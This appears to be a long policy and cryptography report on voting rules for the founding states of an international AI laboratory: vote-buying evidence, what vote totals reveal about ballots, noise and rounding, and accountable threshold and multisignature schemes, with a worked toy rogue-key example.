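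Secrecy also has to be believable. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that politicians can weaken voters' trust in the secret ballot by offering to buy votes. In their survey experiment in Mexico, offering goods eroded that trust under certain conditions, which makes the bribe effective even if nobody can see the ballot. Governments can hire cryptographers to check a voting scheme, so an offer alone should do less to weaken their trust. But a bribe could work in much the same way on a delegate who suspects that the combiner's logs have leaked.

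Testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* suggests that Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tried to convince jurors he had already bought the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this doesn't expect to decide the verdict and will accept a smaller bribe. The paper also finds that a buyer who bribes more members than necessary can pay each of them less. If founders sign over several days and others can watch the approvals arrive, a buyer can show undecided founders that the motion will pass anyway. Hiding partial signatures until the deadline would prevent this, even if the laboratory published all the names afterwards.

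### When the rewards come from home

Outside pressure need not be corrupt. In *A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees*, Seidmann (2009) studies members who care about both the decision and the rewards outsiders give them for representing the outsiders' interests. When there are two options, a private committee serves the organization's goals better than either a public committee or a randomly chosen member deciding alone. Outsiders in symmetric positions do best with a public committee.

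Felgenhauer (2003), in a working paper for the European Central Bank, argues that open committees can go wrong because a member who votes insincerely in public benefits even when that vote isn't decisive. In a larger committee, each vote is less often decisive, so members have less reason to vote sincerely. This should be a smaller problem for nine founders than for the 185 Parties to CITES.

In Seidmann's private committees, dissenters vote for something better for the organization than the winning decision, while in his public committees they vote for something worse. If that applied to the laboratory, its managers should take a secret refusal more seriously than a public one, which may be meant for an audience at home. But his committees decide by plurality, while the founders need six approvals.

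The larger difficulty is that cabinets, not the delegates they instruct, weigh the laboratory's interests against rewards from outside. The model can still apply if each cabinet is treated as a committee member and its voters, industries and allies as the outsiders. But a founding state's citizens are entitled to representation. If their government voted against their wishes for the good of the project, they would have a legitimate complaint, even though the organization in Seidmann's model would gain.

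Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, combined a model with laboratory experiments. The committee members in their model vary in competence and bias, worry about their careers and may abstain. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting does so otherwise. The experiments were consistent with this. National interests are large biases, which would favour open votes in the laboratory, but the effect depends on members wanting to look competent, and that fits an independent expert better than a diplomat following instructions.

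In another model, experts judge a project for someone who already thinks highly of it and will resent a refusal. They lower their standard for approval, and lower it further when votes are public. An American proposal to deploy a new AI model would put the other founders in this position. Secrecy would make them more likely to refuse, which is an advantage if the laboratory's main concern is approving something dangerous.

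As a partial solution, *A Capture Theory of Committees* suggests keeping committee members anonymous to outsiders while holding them accountable for their votes. A treaty could do this for the technical assessors who advise its founders, but it can't make the founders themselves anonymous. The paper also finds that the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake.

### Aid and votes

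Evidence about governments comes mostly from bodies that vote openly, where a buyer can check the votes it bought. The UN Security Council is close in size to the founders, with fifteen members and nine votes needed to pass a resolution. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* compares the Council's votes from 1960 to 2015 with American aid and with loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Allies of the United States received more bilateral aid when they voted with it.

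Less friendly states did not. *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, an account of the same research for general readers, says this is because an American government risks becoming unpopular with voters if the press discovers it paying hostile states for votes. The researchers suspected that the money for those states went through the IMF and the World Bank, where the United States has a say in lending. Separate research on IMF lending, covering failed as well as successful resolutions, also found evidence of vote-buying.

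Eight of Forethought's nine founding states are close partners of the United States, so the finding about allies is the relevant one. These eight are also rich and don't depend on aid, so a buyer would have to offer them something more valuable for their votes, such as chips or military support. The study can't show what would have happened under secret ballots.

Detecting this kind of payment requires matching it to votes, which is difficult in most organizations because the agenda and the coalitions keep changing. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, therefore studied the International Whaling Commission, where two fixed blocs of donors opposed each other over one issue for three decades while aid recipients changed sides. He could examine whether donors changed their aid when recipients switched, but only because the commission's votes were on the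 record, as the opponents of Japan's proposal for secret ballots had wanted.

Making votes public does not help when a delegate is paid and nobody records the payment. *Vote-buying mars Africa's quest for ivory trade* (Koro), a partisan article from the 2019 CITES meeting, alleges that Western animal rights groups paid for African delegates' travel and offered them lecture fees and research grants. Ivonne Higuero, the CITES secretary-general, replied that she had no evidence of vote-buying and that the complaining states should supply it. CITES asked delegates to disclose outside funding, but disclosure was voluntary. A laboratory could require it whether votes are secret or attributable.

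Private deals can also hurt members left out of them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines trade flows after all the World Trade Organization disputes between 1995 and 2011. When the parties settled early and in private, the complaining country gained disproportionately more than other members. This extra gain disappeared when a ruling made the facts public, and it shrank when other countries took part in the dispute. This is direct evidence about governments acting on national instructions, but it concerns secret deals, which can also precede an open vote. Six founders could agree in private to share a model on terms that disadvantage the other three, then sign openly.

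### Legislators who became easier to watch

The Swiss parliament is a good test of what happens when votes become easier to see. The 46 members of its upper house voted by show of hands until spring 2014, when counting errors and media pressure led them to adopt electronic voting and publish names for some votes, including final votes on bills. The lower house, which had published names since 2007, votes on the same bills on the same day. Economists used the lower house as a comparison and studied about 68,000 individual decisions in 298 final votes between December 2011 and November 2015. They took most of the upper house's votes from before the reform from video recordings.

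Before the reform, upper-house members broke with their party's majority about 10% of the time. The reform reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, or roughly one more member voting with the party in each vote, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Members standing for re-election reduced their deviations by 2.7 points, while those retiring showed no significant change. Members with safe seats moved further toward their parties than those facing close races. Two members from the same canton but different parties also voted alike less often. The economists concluded that parties gained influence at the voters' expense, at least in the short run.

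Votes in the Swiss upper house were never secret, since anyone could watch the videos. The reform only made them easier to check, and that was enough to change some votes. A published list of signers would do the same for nine founding states, though the pressure would come from allies with influence over their other interests instead of from a party. Two differences weaken the comparison. Only about 1% of Swiss bills fail at the final vote, so members could please their party without affecting the outcome. Members also decided for themselves, while a state's delegate follows instructions, so an ally would have to pressure the cabinet.

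Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, publicized the activities of a random sample of delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. According to Anderson's comment on the study, *Sunshine Works*, the delegates curtailed their speech, and those who had spoken most critically were punished. Anderson's title suggests a more favorable view of openness. The experiment took place under an authoritarian government and concerned what delegates said and did in the assembly, so it isn't a direct test of secret voting. It is most relevant to the laboratory's debates, where delegates and scientists may speak less frankly if their superiors can read every remark, even when everyone already knows how their government will vote.

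Observation can also improve behaviour. Some laboratory experiments suggest that people are more willing to put the common good ahead of their own interests when others can see how they vote, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued. The subjects vote on their own behalf and answer to nobody, so the results may not apply well to governments.

### Telling parliament without telling everyone

Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from accountability is "strong and well advised", meaning that the people watching can tell a good vote from a bad one. He found that five central banks fitted this rule. The European Central Bank and the Bundesbank, where members might favour their own countries or regions, kept votes secret, while the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan published them. Five cases that he knew before writing the paper are weak support, but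 the condition is useful. The evidence for a motion on model weights may be classified, and a parliament that can't see it would struggle to judge the vote.

A confidential parliamentary committee could see both the evidence and the vote. But the government would have to prove to the committee how the state voted, and it could show the same proof to a foreign buyer. The committee could require the government to hand over the device's log and forbid it to show the log to anyone else. That rule would protect a state that wants to resist pressure. A government that wants to sell its vote would break the rule, so protection against vote selling depends on whether the committee can catch violations.

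Delaying publication has a similar weakness. If the laboratory published names after five years, a foreign power could wait until then to pay or retaliate. By that time the ministers responsible might have left office, and parliament could no longer do much about the vote. A shorter delay, ending before the next election, would help voters at home and foreign governments equally.

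## Calculating what the result alone gives away

The published result of any secret vote is evidence about the individual votes. Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues (2015) give the extreme case in *SoK*, a survey of definitions of ballot privacy. If all the voters choose the same candidate and the system publishes each candidate's total, anyone can tell how everybody voted, even though the cryptography has worked perfectly.

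Cryptographers therefore define ballot secrecy to exclude whatever the result itself reveals. In the test that *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes, an attacker writes two lists of votes with the same totals, and a coin flip decides which list goes into the election. The attacker then sees the ballots, the result and the proof of the count, and has to say which list was used. A scheme keeps ballots secret if the attacker can't do noticeably better than chance. Since both lists produce the same result, the result can't help the attacker tell them apart. The system in *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) protects votes against any coalition of voters, except for what they can infer from the published results.

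No choice of cryptography can hide what the result itself reveals about individual votes. This information is usually negligible in an election with millions of voters. With nine states it isn't, but the calculations are short.

### Nine equal votes

Suppose the nine founders have one vote each, and the laboratory announces that the thirty-day run passed by 6 to 3. An outsider who knows nothing else about the founders should put the probability that any given founder approved at 6/9, or 67%.

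A founder can infer more than the outsider because it knows its own vote. If Canada voted no, the other eight founders cast all six yes votes, so Canada should think each of them 75% (6/8) likely to have voted yes. If Canada and another founder that voted no tell each other their votes, that rises to 86% (6/7) for each of the remaining seven. If three founders that voted no do this, they know that the other six all voted yes.

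Public statements have the same effect. Some CITES members promised to disclose their own secret votes, and in a body of nine, each disclosure would narrow down how the others could have voted. Comparing the counts from two votes can also reveal how a state voted. If a motion passes 6 to 3, and then 5 to 3 when the vote is repeated a week later without Canada's delegate, Canada probably voted for it the first time.

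Results alone can also reveal votes in ordinary elections. *vVote* (2014), which describes a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, acknowledges that privacy is impossible if everyone in a polling place votes the same way and officials announce that place's results separately. A large election can merge small polling places before publishing results, but the laboratory has no other votes to merge with its nine.

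### Publishing only "passed" or "failed"

The laboratory could withhold the count. A six-of-nine signature that hides its signers does roughly this, since it shows only that at least six founders approved.

Each founder can approve or refuse, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of votes. If an outsider has no idea how anyone will vote and treats the founders as independent, all 512 are equally likely. The chance that Canada approved, once the laboratory announces "passed", follows from counting patterns:

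- Six founders approve in 84 patterns, seven in 36, eight in 9 and all nine in 1. The motion therefore passes in 130 patterns.
- Canada approves and the motion passes if at least five of the other eight also approve. This happens in 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 patterns.
- The chance that Canada approved is 93/130, or about 71.5%.

If the laboratory announces "failed", 512 − 130 = 382 patterns remain possible. Canada approves in 256 of the 512 patterns, and 256 − 93 = 163 of those fail. The chance that Canada approved is 163/382, or about 43%.

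"Passed" alone is stronger evidence that Canada approved than a count of 6 to 3, because "passed" also includes cases in which more than six founders approved. Even if the count is withheld, some founders can work out how the others voted. Three founders that know they all refused can infer from "passed" that the other six approved, and five that know they all approved can infer from "failed" that the other four refused.

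The threshold also limits how many governments can falsely claim at home that they refused. If four governments claim this about a motion that passed, at least one is lying, though outsiders can't tell which.

### Measuring the leak

A designer comparing disclosure rules needs a single number for each. *How Private Is Your Voting?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) uses the largest difference that one voter's choice can make to the probability of any set of results. This difference is zero if the result reveals nothing about the voter and 100% if it always reveals the vote. *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt) uses a related measure, which Bernhard and colleagues describe as the probability that an attacker notices when one voter changes its vote while the other votes follow a given distribution.

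If only "passed" or "failed" is published, Canada's vote changes the result when exactly five of the other eight founders approve, which has a probability of 56/256, or 21.9%. If the count is published, Canada's vote has the largest effect on the chance that at least five founders approve. That chance is 163/256 if Canada approves and 93/256 if it refuses, a difference of 27.3 percentage points. An outsider guessing Canada's vote would be right half the time with no result, 61% of the time after seeing "passed" or "failed", and 64% of the time after seeing the count.

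Withholding the count thus makes little difference when founders are as likely to refuse as to approve. It matters much more when they usually agree:

| Chance that each founder approves | Leak from "passed" or "failed" | Leak from the count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.9% | 27.3% |
| 67% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 43.0% |

If everyone expects approval, "passed" raises an outsider's estimate that Canada voted yes only from 90% to 90.3%, while a count of 9 to 0 shows that it did. A "failed" result is rare but damages secrecy under either rule, since it lowers the estimate to 54% even without a count.

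The middle row illustrates a general result that Liu and colleagues prove. When the threshold equals the expected share of approvals, the leak from announcing only the winner shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the body's size. Otherwise it shrinks exponentially as the body grows. The leak from a full count always shrinks at the square-root rate. At even odds, a count of all 185 CITES Parties would leak roughly 6% about any one of them, compared with 27% for nine founders.

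Liu and colleagues also estimated the leak for votes among three options, which might apply to a choice between three companies to build the laboratory's models. For nine voters under plurality rule, their fitted formulas give a leak of about 31% if the laboratory publishes the totals and 26% if it names only the winner.

All these figures assume that states vote independently, but allies do not. If the outsider knows that the United Kingdom usually follows the United States, it can infer a good deal about one vote from the other, and the leak can be larger than in the table.

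Other researchers measure the leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Nine votes at even odds contain nine bits. On average, announcing only "passed" or "failed" reveals 0.8 of them, and announcing the count reveals 2.6. A designer should also check the worst case, a unanimous count, which reveals all nine.

The leak also depends on who learns the count. In the scheme from *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), the public may see only the result, while dishonest counters may learn as much as they would if the system published the full count. Other methods hide the total from the counters too, which matters if the laboratory's own staff count the votes.

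### Votes of different weight

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes and decides most questions by simple majority. Such a motion passes exactly when the United States approves it, so the result reveals the American vote even if the ballots are secret. It reveals nothing about the other members' votes, which can't change the result. On a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, a motion that passes must have had American approval, but one that fails leaves the American vote uncertain.

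Publishing the weighted total exposes the smaller states too. Forethought gives the other eight founders 15% between them and doesn't say how they would divide it. The weights in the following example are invented, and only the founders vote:

52, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.4

These add up to 67. Suppose the laboratory announces that the states in favour had a combined weight of 61.9. The states against then had 5.1. The United States is too large to be among them. The six weights from 4 down to 1 are all multiples of a half, so only the state with 0.6 can account for the final 0.1. It must have refused, and the state with 0.4 must have approved. The remaining 4.5 points of opposition can come from only three combinations:

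| Weights of the states that refused | Number of approvals | Six-of-nine founders' test |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5 and 0.6 | 6 | Passed |
| 2.5, 2 and 0.6 | 6 | Passed |
| 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.6 | 5 | Failed |

One published number leaves only three of the 512 possible voting patterns. If the laboratory also announces that the motion met the founders' test, two remain. Anyone can then name the votes of five states. Of the other four, the states with 3 and 1.5 voted one way and those with 2.5 and 2 voted the other way. Each of these four knows its own vote and can therefore work out all nine. If any of them tells an ally how it voted, the ally can too.

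The total in my example, 61.9, isn't unusually revealing. The 512 patterns produce 166 different totals, so each total matches about three patterns on average. If states could also abstain, there would be 19,683 patterns, which a laptop could check in well under a second.

The founders could avoid most of this by choosing different weights. If the eight smaller founders held 1.875% each, a total would show only how many of them approved. If the United States and five of them approved, 56 different combinations of states could have produced the total. States that have paid different amounts for their equity might object to equal votes, but they could agree on whole-number weights, which allow more combinations to produce the same total.

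### Recovering ballots from real weighted votes

*B-Privacy*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, tested this kind of inference on votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). These are groups, mostly in cryptocurrency, whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Because DAOs generally publish every ballot, the researchers could try to recover the ballots from the totals alone and check their answers against the record. They used 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs, put to a vote between September 2020 and February 2025.

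The analysis combined two attacks. The whale attack, named after the cryptocurrency term for large holders, looks for a voter whose weight exceeds an option's total, since that voter can't have chosen the option. The attacker then subtracts the voter's weight from the winning side and repeats the comparison, because the smaller total may expose another voter. In the invented example, the United States outweighs the 5.1 points against the motion, so it must have approved. Subtracting its weight leaves 9.9 for and 5.1 against, and the attack stops because no remaining state outweighs either total.

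The attacker then runs a subset-sum attack on the remaining voters. For each one, a computer searches for ways to divide the others between the two sides that match the totals. If the totals can be matched with the voter on only one side, the attacker knows its vote. Each additional voter doubles the search, but a standard shortcut splits the voters in half and matches the partial sums, which makes the attack practical for up to about 45 voters.

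The attacks identified at least one voter's choice with certainty in 81% of proposals (3,118) and every voter's choice in 29% (1,122). In those 3,118 proposals, they recovered an average of 41.6% of the ballots, which carried 85.1% of the voting weight because large voters were the easiest to expose.

Results for small groups are the most relevant to a laboratory. Among the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters, the attacks recovered every ballot in 791, or 90%. They failed to do so in the other 87 only because voters with identical weights had voted differently, which supports giving the smaller founders equal weights. DAO tokens usually have 18 decimal places, so two different groups of voters almost never have the same total weight. Treaty weights would be rounder and leave more ambiguity, as shown by the three voting patterns that remain possible in the example.

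A larger membership doesn't guarantee privacy. Arbitrum, a DAO, had about ten times as many voters per proposal as Aavegotchi, another DAO, but was more exposed because its tokens were concentrated among fewer holders. In votes won by more than 90 points, the whale attack exposed 88% of Arbitrum's voting weight and 38% of Aavegotchi's.

### What the count is worth to a buyer

A buyer can bribe voters without being certain how they voted, as long as the payment rule rewards the right vote more often than the wrong one. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore measure privacy by B-privacy, the smallest total of bribes a buyer must offer to get the result it wants with a chosen probability, given what the count discloses. Their model assumes that voters can't prove how they voted, so the buyer can infer votes only from the published result. Plain threshold signatures don't meet this condition,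 because a voter can show a partial signature as proof.

In the model, approving makes the result the voter doesn't want more likely by an amount called the voter's pivotality, and it makes the bribe more likely by an amount called the bribe margin. The voter approves if the bribe times the bribe margin is at least the loss from the unwanted result times the pivotality. The buyer does best to pay whenever the published result is at least as likely after a yes as after a no. With a roll-call, the bribe margin is 100%. If the laboratory announces only the winner, the bribe margin equals the pivotality, so the bribe must be at least as large as the loss.

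For the founders with equal votes, pivotality and bribe margin are the two leaks in the earlier table. If each founder would lose 100 million dollars from a bad motion, the bribes needed to win over one of them, in millions of dollars, are:

| Chance that each other founder approves | Roll-call | Published count | "Passed" or "failed" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.9 | 80 | 100 |
| 67% | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
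| 90% | 3.3 | 7.7 | 100 |

The last row shows the danger of publishing counts. When the others will probably approve, the buyer can promise to pay only if the count is 9 to 0. A founder that refuses is certain to lose the bribe, and its refusal is unlikely to stop the motion. Each founder that accepts makes the next one cheaper to bribe. Dal Bó's nine-dollar scheme goes further by offering a separate payment for decisive votes. The model by Breckenridge and colleagues allows only one fixed sum per voter, so it understates how cheaply an open vote can be bought.

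### Adding noise to the count

Breckenridge and colleagues propose publishing a slightly wrong vote count together with the true winner. Their method adds a random number to the total, drawn from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Without the true winner, this noise could make a narrow defeat look like a victory, which is why Liu and colleagues consider noise unsuitable for most voting. Deriving the random number from a cryptographic commitment to the ballots also makes it possible to prove that nobody tampered with the noise.

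The researchers set the noise so that the published total was within 10 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. They then simulated a vote buyer who wanted a 90% chance of success on 2,503 yes-or-no proposals in 27 DAOs. Noise multiplied the cost of bribery by 3.5 on average (geometric mean). The paper's introduction describes this as a gain over exact totals, but its experiments compare the noisy count with full disclosure of every ballot. The choice of baseline shouldn't matter much where exact totals already reveal nearly every ballot, as they do in small groups.

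The average also leaves out the case most like Forethought's plan, in which one voter holds more than half the weight. The researchers excluded such proposals because the result reveals that voter's choice, and no amount of noise can hide it. Noise worked best in four DAOs where, on average, more than ten voters had to switch sides to change the result. The preprint by Breckenridge and colleagues (2025) covered 3,582 proposals in 30 DAOs and found that large holders limited what any method could achieve. Noise raised the cost by a factor of 4.1 among proposals that needed at least five voters to switch. With nine equal votes and a threshold of six, at least five switches are needed only when a motion has one approval or none.

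Noise of that size would barely hide the count in a body of nine. Ten per cent of nine votes is 0.9 of a vote, and an observer who rounded the published figure to the nearest whole number would recover the true count 81% of the time. In the invented weighted example, the noise would usually stay within 6.7 points. That would help hide the votes of states with weights of 0.4 or 0.6, but a buyer could still reward the state with a weight of 4 up to 59 percentage points more often for approving than for refusing. The United States' vote would be visible under any tolerable amount of noise, since the total is at least 52 if it approves and at most 15 if it doesn't.

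### Whether states would accept an inexact count

States would probably reject a noisy count. With nine equal votes, the noise would have to be several votes wide to protect anyone, and the chair might have to announce that a motion needing six votes had failed with a noisy count of 7.2 in favour. Governments also use the margin to decide whether to try again, and noise would obscure it. After the complaints about CITES's voting machines, it would be hard to explain to a suspicious foreign ministry a proof that the random number was generated fairly.

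Rounding is easier to defend because the announcement stays true. The European Central Bank does something similar when it reports roughly how much support an argument had. If the laboratory rounded the total of 61.9 to 62, 25 voting patterns would fit instead of three, or 17 if the founders' test was known to have passed. *Kite* (2025), a system for delegating votes in DAOs, publishes percentages instead of absolute voting power. Percentages hide less when everyone knows the weights, as they would here, and announcing 92% in favour would leave 16 patterns.

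Rounding the count does little to hide votes of equal weight. Suppose the laboratory announced only whether a successful motion had six or seven approvals, or eight or nine. If each founder was equally likely to approve or refuse beforehand, an outsider would think each 70% likely to have approved in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so a near-unanimous result would still almost reveal how each founder voted. Kite suggests revealing only the winning option when few delegates vote, which suits nine founders better. The laboratory would have to apply this rule to every vote, including unanimous ones, because if it published a count whenever all nine agreed, a missing count would show that somebody had refused.

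## Recording which states approved

A laboratory that wants a record of which states approved can use an accountable threshold signature, which identifies the states that signed. An accountable-subgroup multisignature is similar, but it lets any group of states sign, and whoever checks the signature decides whether the group is large enough. In both schemes, each state needs a secret that the other states can't work out, even if they all cooperate.

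### Separate signatures

Each founder could make its own key pair, publish the public key and sign the motion with the secret key. Its key share is then a complete key instead of a piece of one. The chips store all nine public keys and run the model if they receive valid signatures from at least six founders. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* calls this the trivial scheme. Their own scheme encrypts the record of who signed so that only the holder of a tracing key can read it. Bitcoin users already rely on the trivial scheme for accounts that need several owners' approval. The record grows with the number of signers, but six signatures of a common type take only 384 bytes.

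Adding the signers' names to the message doesn't make a joined threshold signature a reliable record of who signed. As Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001) explain in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, the signers can write down any names they like. Under a 3-of-6 threshold, states a, b and c can sign and name d, e and f. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, at least three of the named states must have signed, but an investigator couldn't tell which ones.

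Framing means making a signature appear to come from a state that did not sign. Shamir's method allows a worse form of it. In the earlier two-of-three example, states 1 and 2 could compare shares, work out that state 3 holds 16 and act in its name. Similarly, any six founders that pool their shares can work out the other three founders' shares. Founders that choose their keys independently don't have this problem.

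Micali and colleagues treat a list of separate signatures as the standard that any shorter scheme must match. In their version, each member signs the list of signers along with the message, so it knows in advance who will share the responsibility. Governments may care about this because a founding state might approve a motion alongside five allies but not alongside five rivals.

### Joining the signatures

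Micali and colleagues use Schnorr signatures to shrink the list to the length of one signature. These signatures rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. A computer can quickly raise a public number g to a secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The problem is to recover the power from the remainder, and nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer if the numbers are large enough.

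1. Each founder chooses a secret key s and publishes the public key P = g^s.
2. The founders that intend to approve agree on the signing set. Each picks a random one-time number r and sends g^r to the combiner, which multiplies these values together and returns the product, the joint nonce R.
3. Each founder puts R, the motion and the signing set through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable number. The result is the challenge c.
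4. Each founder returns r + c × s. The combiner adds these responses to get z and publishes R, z and the signing set.
5. Anyone can check that g^z = R × (the product of the signers' public keys)^c.

The check works because z is the sum of the one-time numbers plus c times the sum of the secret keys. For example, suppose there are two signers, g = 2, the challenge c is 2, and the prime is 23, which is far too small for real use. The remainders of powers of 2 after division by 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the responses are remainders after division by 11.

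| | Canada | Japan | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 3 | 5 | |
| Public key | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| One-time number | 4 | 6 | |
| 2 to that power | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| Response | 10 | 5 | 4 |

One side of the check is 2⁴ = 16. The other is 12 × 3² = 108, which also leaves 16 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid for Canada and Japan. If someone replaced Japan's name with another founder's, the challenge and the product of the public keys would both change, and with numbers of a realistic size the check would fail.

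Recording which states signed adds almost nothing to a signature's length. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, notes that a signature must be at least long enough to distinguish the possible sets of signers. There are 84 ways to choose six signers from nine founders, so seven bits can identify the set, and nine bits are enough to mark each founder as a signer or not.

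Micali and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of security for such signatures that covers how members create their keys. The attacker in their definition can read, alter and block every message, take over any members, and ask the others to sign any message with any co-signers. The scheme is secure if the attacker, even when it controls eight of the nine founders, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature that names an honest member who never agreed to sign that message with that group.

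They prove that a version of the scheme above, with safeguards for key creation, meets this definition as long as the discrete logarithm problem is hard and the hash function behaves like a random one. The proof also requires a member to finish or abandon one signing session before starting another. A laboratory with a few motions a month could accept this restriction, provided the devices enforce it.

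### The rogue-key attack

Several earlier schemes were insecure because a member could choose its key after seeing everyone else's. One of them had a security proof, but the definition of security it used did not cover key creation. The attack is simple enough to carry out with the small numbers above.

Suppose a dishonest founder waits until Canada has published its public key, 8. The founder picks a secret number, say 7, and calculates 2⁷, which leaves 13 after division by 23. It then divides 13 by Canada's key. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3 here, since 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves 1. The result is 39, which leaves 16, and the founder registers 16 as its public key. Anyone who checks a joint signature from the two states multiplies 8 by 16 and gets 13, and the founder knows that the secret power for 13 is 7.

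It can now sign for both states alone. With a one-time number of 6, R is 18. If the challenge is 2, z is 6 + 2 × 7 = 20, which leaves 9 after division by 11. The two sides of the check are 2⁹ = 512 and 18 × 13² = 3,042. Both leave 6 after division by 23, so the signature is valid and Canada appears to have approved a motion it may never have seen.

With nine founders, the last to register could cancel the keys of five others in the same way. It would then hold a valid approval from six founders without any other founder's vote, so the attack breaks the threshold as well as the record of who approved.

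The usual remedy is to make each founder prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key, for instance by using the secret key to sign a registration message. The dishonest founder can't do this because its secret key would be 7 minus Canada's secret key, and it doesn't know Canada's.

Micali and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on a trusted registry to check these proofs, so in their scheme all members exchange their keys, prove knowledge of the secrets in answer to a single joint challenge, and check one another's proofs. Each member then adds to its public key a short fingerprint of the complete list of keys it checked. One honest state in a signing set is enough to guarantee that the other signers' keys are genuine.

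Ağırtaş and Yayla revised *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup* (2022) in November 2026 because the group setup in the first version was insecure. Each member contributes random numbers during setup. Without a proof that each member knows the numbers behind its contribution, an attacker could forge signatures for any subgroup of two or more. In groups of at least three members, this attack worked even if every member had proved possession of its signing key. A laboratory should therefore demand a proof for every secret that a founding member contributes to the setup.

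### Approvals that arrive separately

Schnorr signers must know the signing set before they begin, and then have to exchange several messages. If one founder drops out halfway, the others have to start again without it. BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures avoid this. Each founder converts the motion into a group element H, raises it to the power of its secret key, and sends the result whenever it is ready. The combiner multiplies the results and attaches the list of signers.

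The check uses a pairing, a function e of two inputs that lets a power move from one input to the other, so that e(a^s, b) = e(a, b^s). Anyone can confirm that e(joined signature, g) equals e(H, the product of the signers' public keys), where g is the public number the founders use to make their public keys. Ağırtaş and Yayla report that checking a signature in their BLS-type scheme takes 1.3 to 1.6 milliseconds for groups of up to 256 members, so speed should not influence the laboratory's choice.

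Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) show in *Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains* that the rogue-key attack also works on plain BLS signatures. They consider it difficult in practice to make every user prove possession of a key, especially in cryptocurrencies, but nine governments could do it at a single ceremony. The paper's defence raises each public key to a power that depends on the complete list of keys, so a founder that registers a rogue key also changes the powers and cannot cancel the other keys.

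A combiner that receives approvals separately can choose whom to name. Micali and colleagues warn that it could become a "guardian angel" for a member that wants a motion to pass without taking responsibility for it, including that member's approval only if the motion would fail without it. The founders can prevent this by sending their approvals to one another as well as to the combiner. Since anyone can combine BLS signatures, any founder could then add a name that the combiner had left out.

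Some schemes omit some states that approved, by design. Boneh and Komlo define their combiner as joining exactly t partial signatures, so under a 6-of-9 threshold, a seventh founder that approved would not appear in the record. An accountable-subgroup multisignature can list all seven, and the chips only need to check that there are at least six. This is a strong reason for a laboratory that wants attributable votes to prefer the multisignature.

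### Checking the treaty's own voting rule

A list of signers also lets the chips apply rules that a simple threshold can't express, such as Forethought's double majority for major decisions. If every voting member had a key, a chip could add up the signers' vote shares, count the founders among them and apply both tests. But vote shares change as countries buy equity, so the chips would need to accept updated share tables signed by the members.

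Boneh, Partap and Waters point out this use of the list in *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys* (2025). Their main contribution is that the checker stores only one short key, however many members there are, instead of every member's public key as in most earlier schemes. In two of their four schemes, members create their own keys without a joint protocol.

Nine public keys of 48 bytes take up only 432 bytes, so the saving would hardly matter to nine founders. One of the four schemes could still be useful because it relies on lattice mathematics, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. A quantum computer that could break Schnorr or BLS signatures could calculate a state's secret key from its public key. Any government could then claim that an old approval was forged, unless the laboratory had kept independently dated copies. The lattice scheme does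 require signers to exchange messages and know in advance who will sign, as Schnorr signatures do.

A small body can also prepare a joint public key for every acceptable signing set. Poelstra (2015), in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, puts these keys in a Merkle tree, which uses hashes to reduce a long list to one short value. The signers attach a short proof that their set's key is on the list. Poelstra calls the method prohibitive for 15 signers out of 30, which would need about 155 million keys. Nine founders have only 130 sets of six or more, and the treaty could leave out any set without enough votes.

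Researchers are also developing schemes in which the signature itself accounts for members' weights. *Efficient Fine-grained Accountable Weighted Threshold Signature for Conditional Privacy-preserving Lending Transactions* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed to let regulators trace illegal loan approvals. A laboratory with nine founders and open votes can get the same effect from a list of names and a table of weights, which a foreign ministry can inspect more easily.

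### Signed refusals and abstentions

None of these signatures records a refusal. To get a full record, the laboratory could ask every state to sign one of three messages before a deadline: "approve", "refuse" or "abstain". Each message would include the motion's number, and the chips would count only approvals. The secretariat would then know how each state answered and which states did not reply.

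The chips should not wait for all nine statements, because any founder could then block a motion by saying nothing. States should send their refusals to one another as well as to the secretariat, in case the secretariat loses one. The treaty also needs a rule for a state that signs two different answers to the same motion. The signatures would prove that it had done so, and the simplest rule is to count the state as refusing.

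A signed refusal also proves how a state voted. A minister could show it to parliament, or to someone who had paid to have the motion blocked. Signed refusals therefore make sense mainly where the members have already decided that votes should be public.

### Stolen keys

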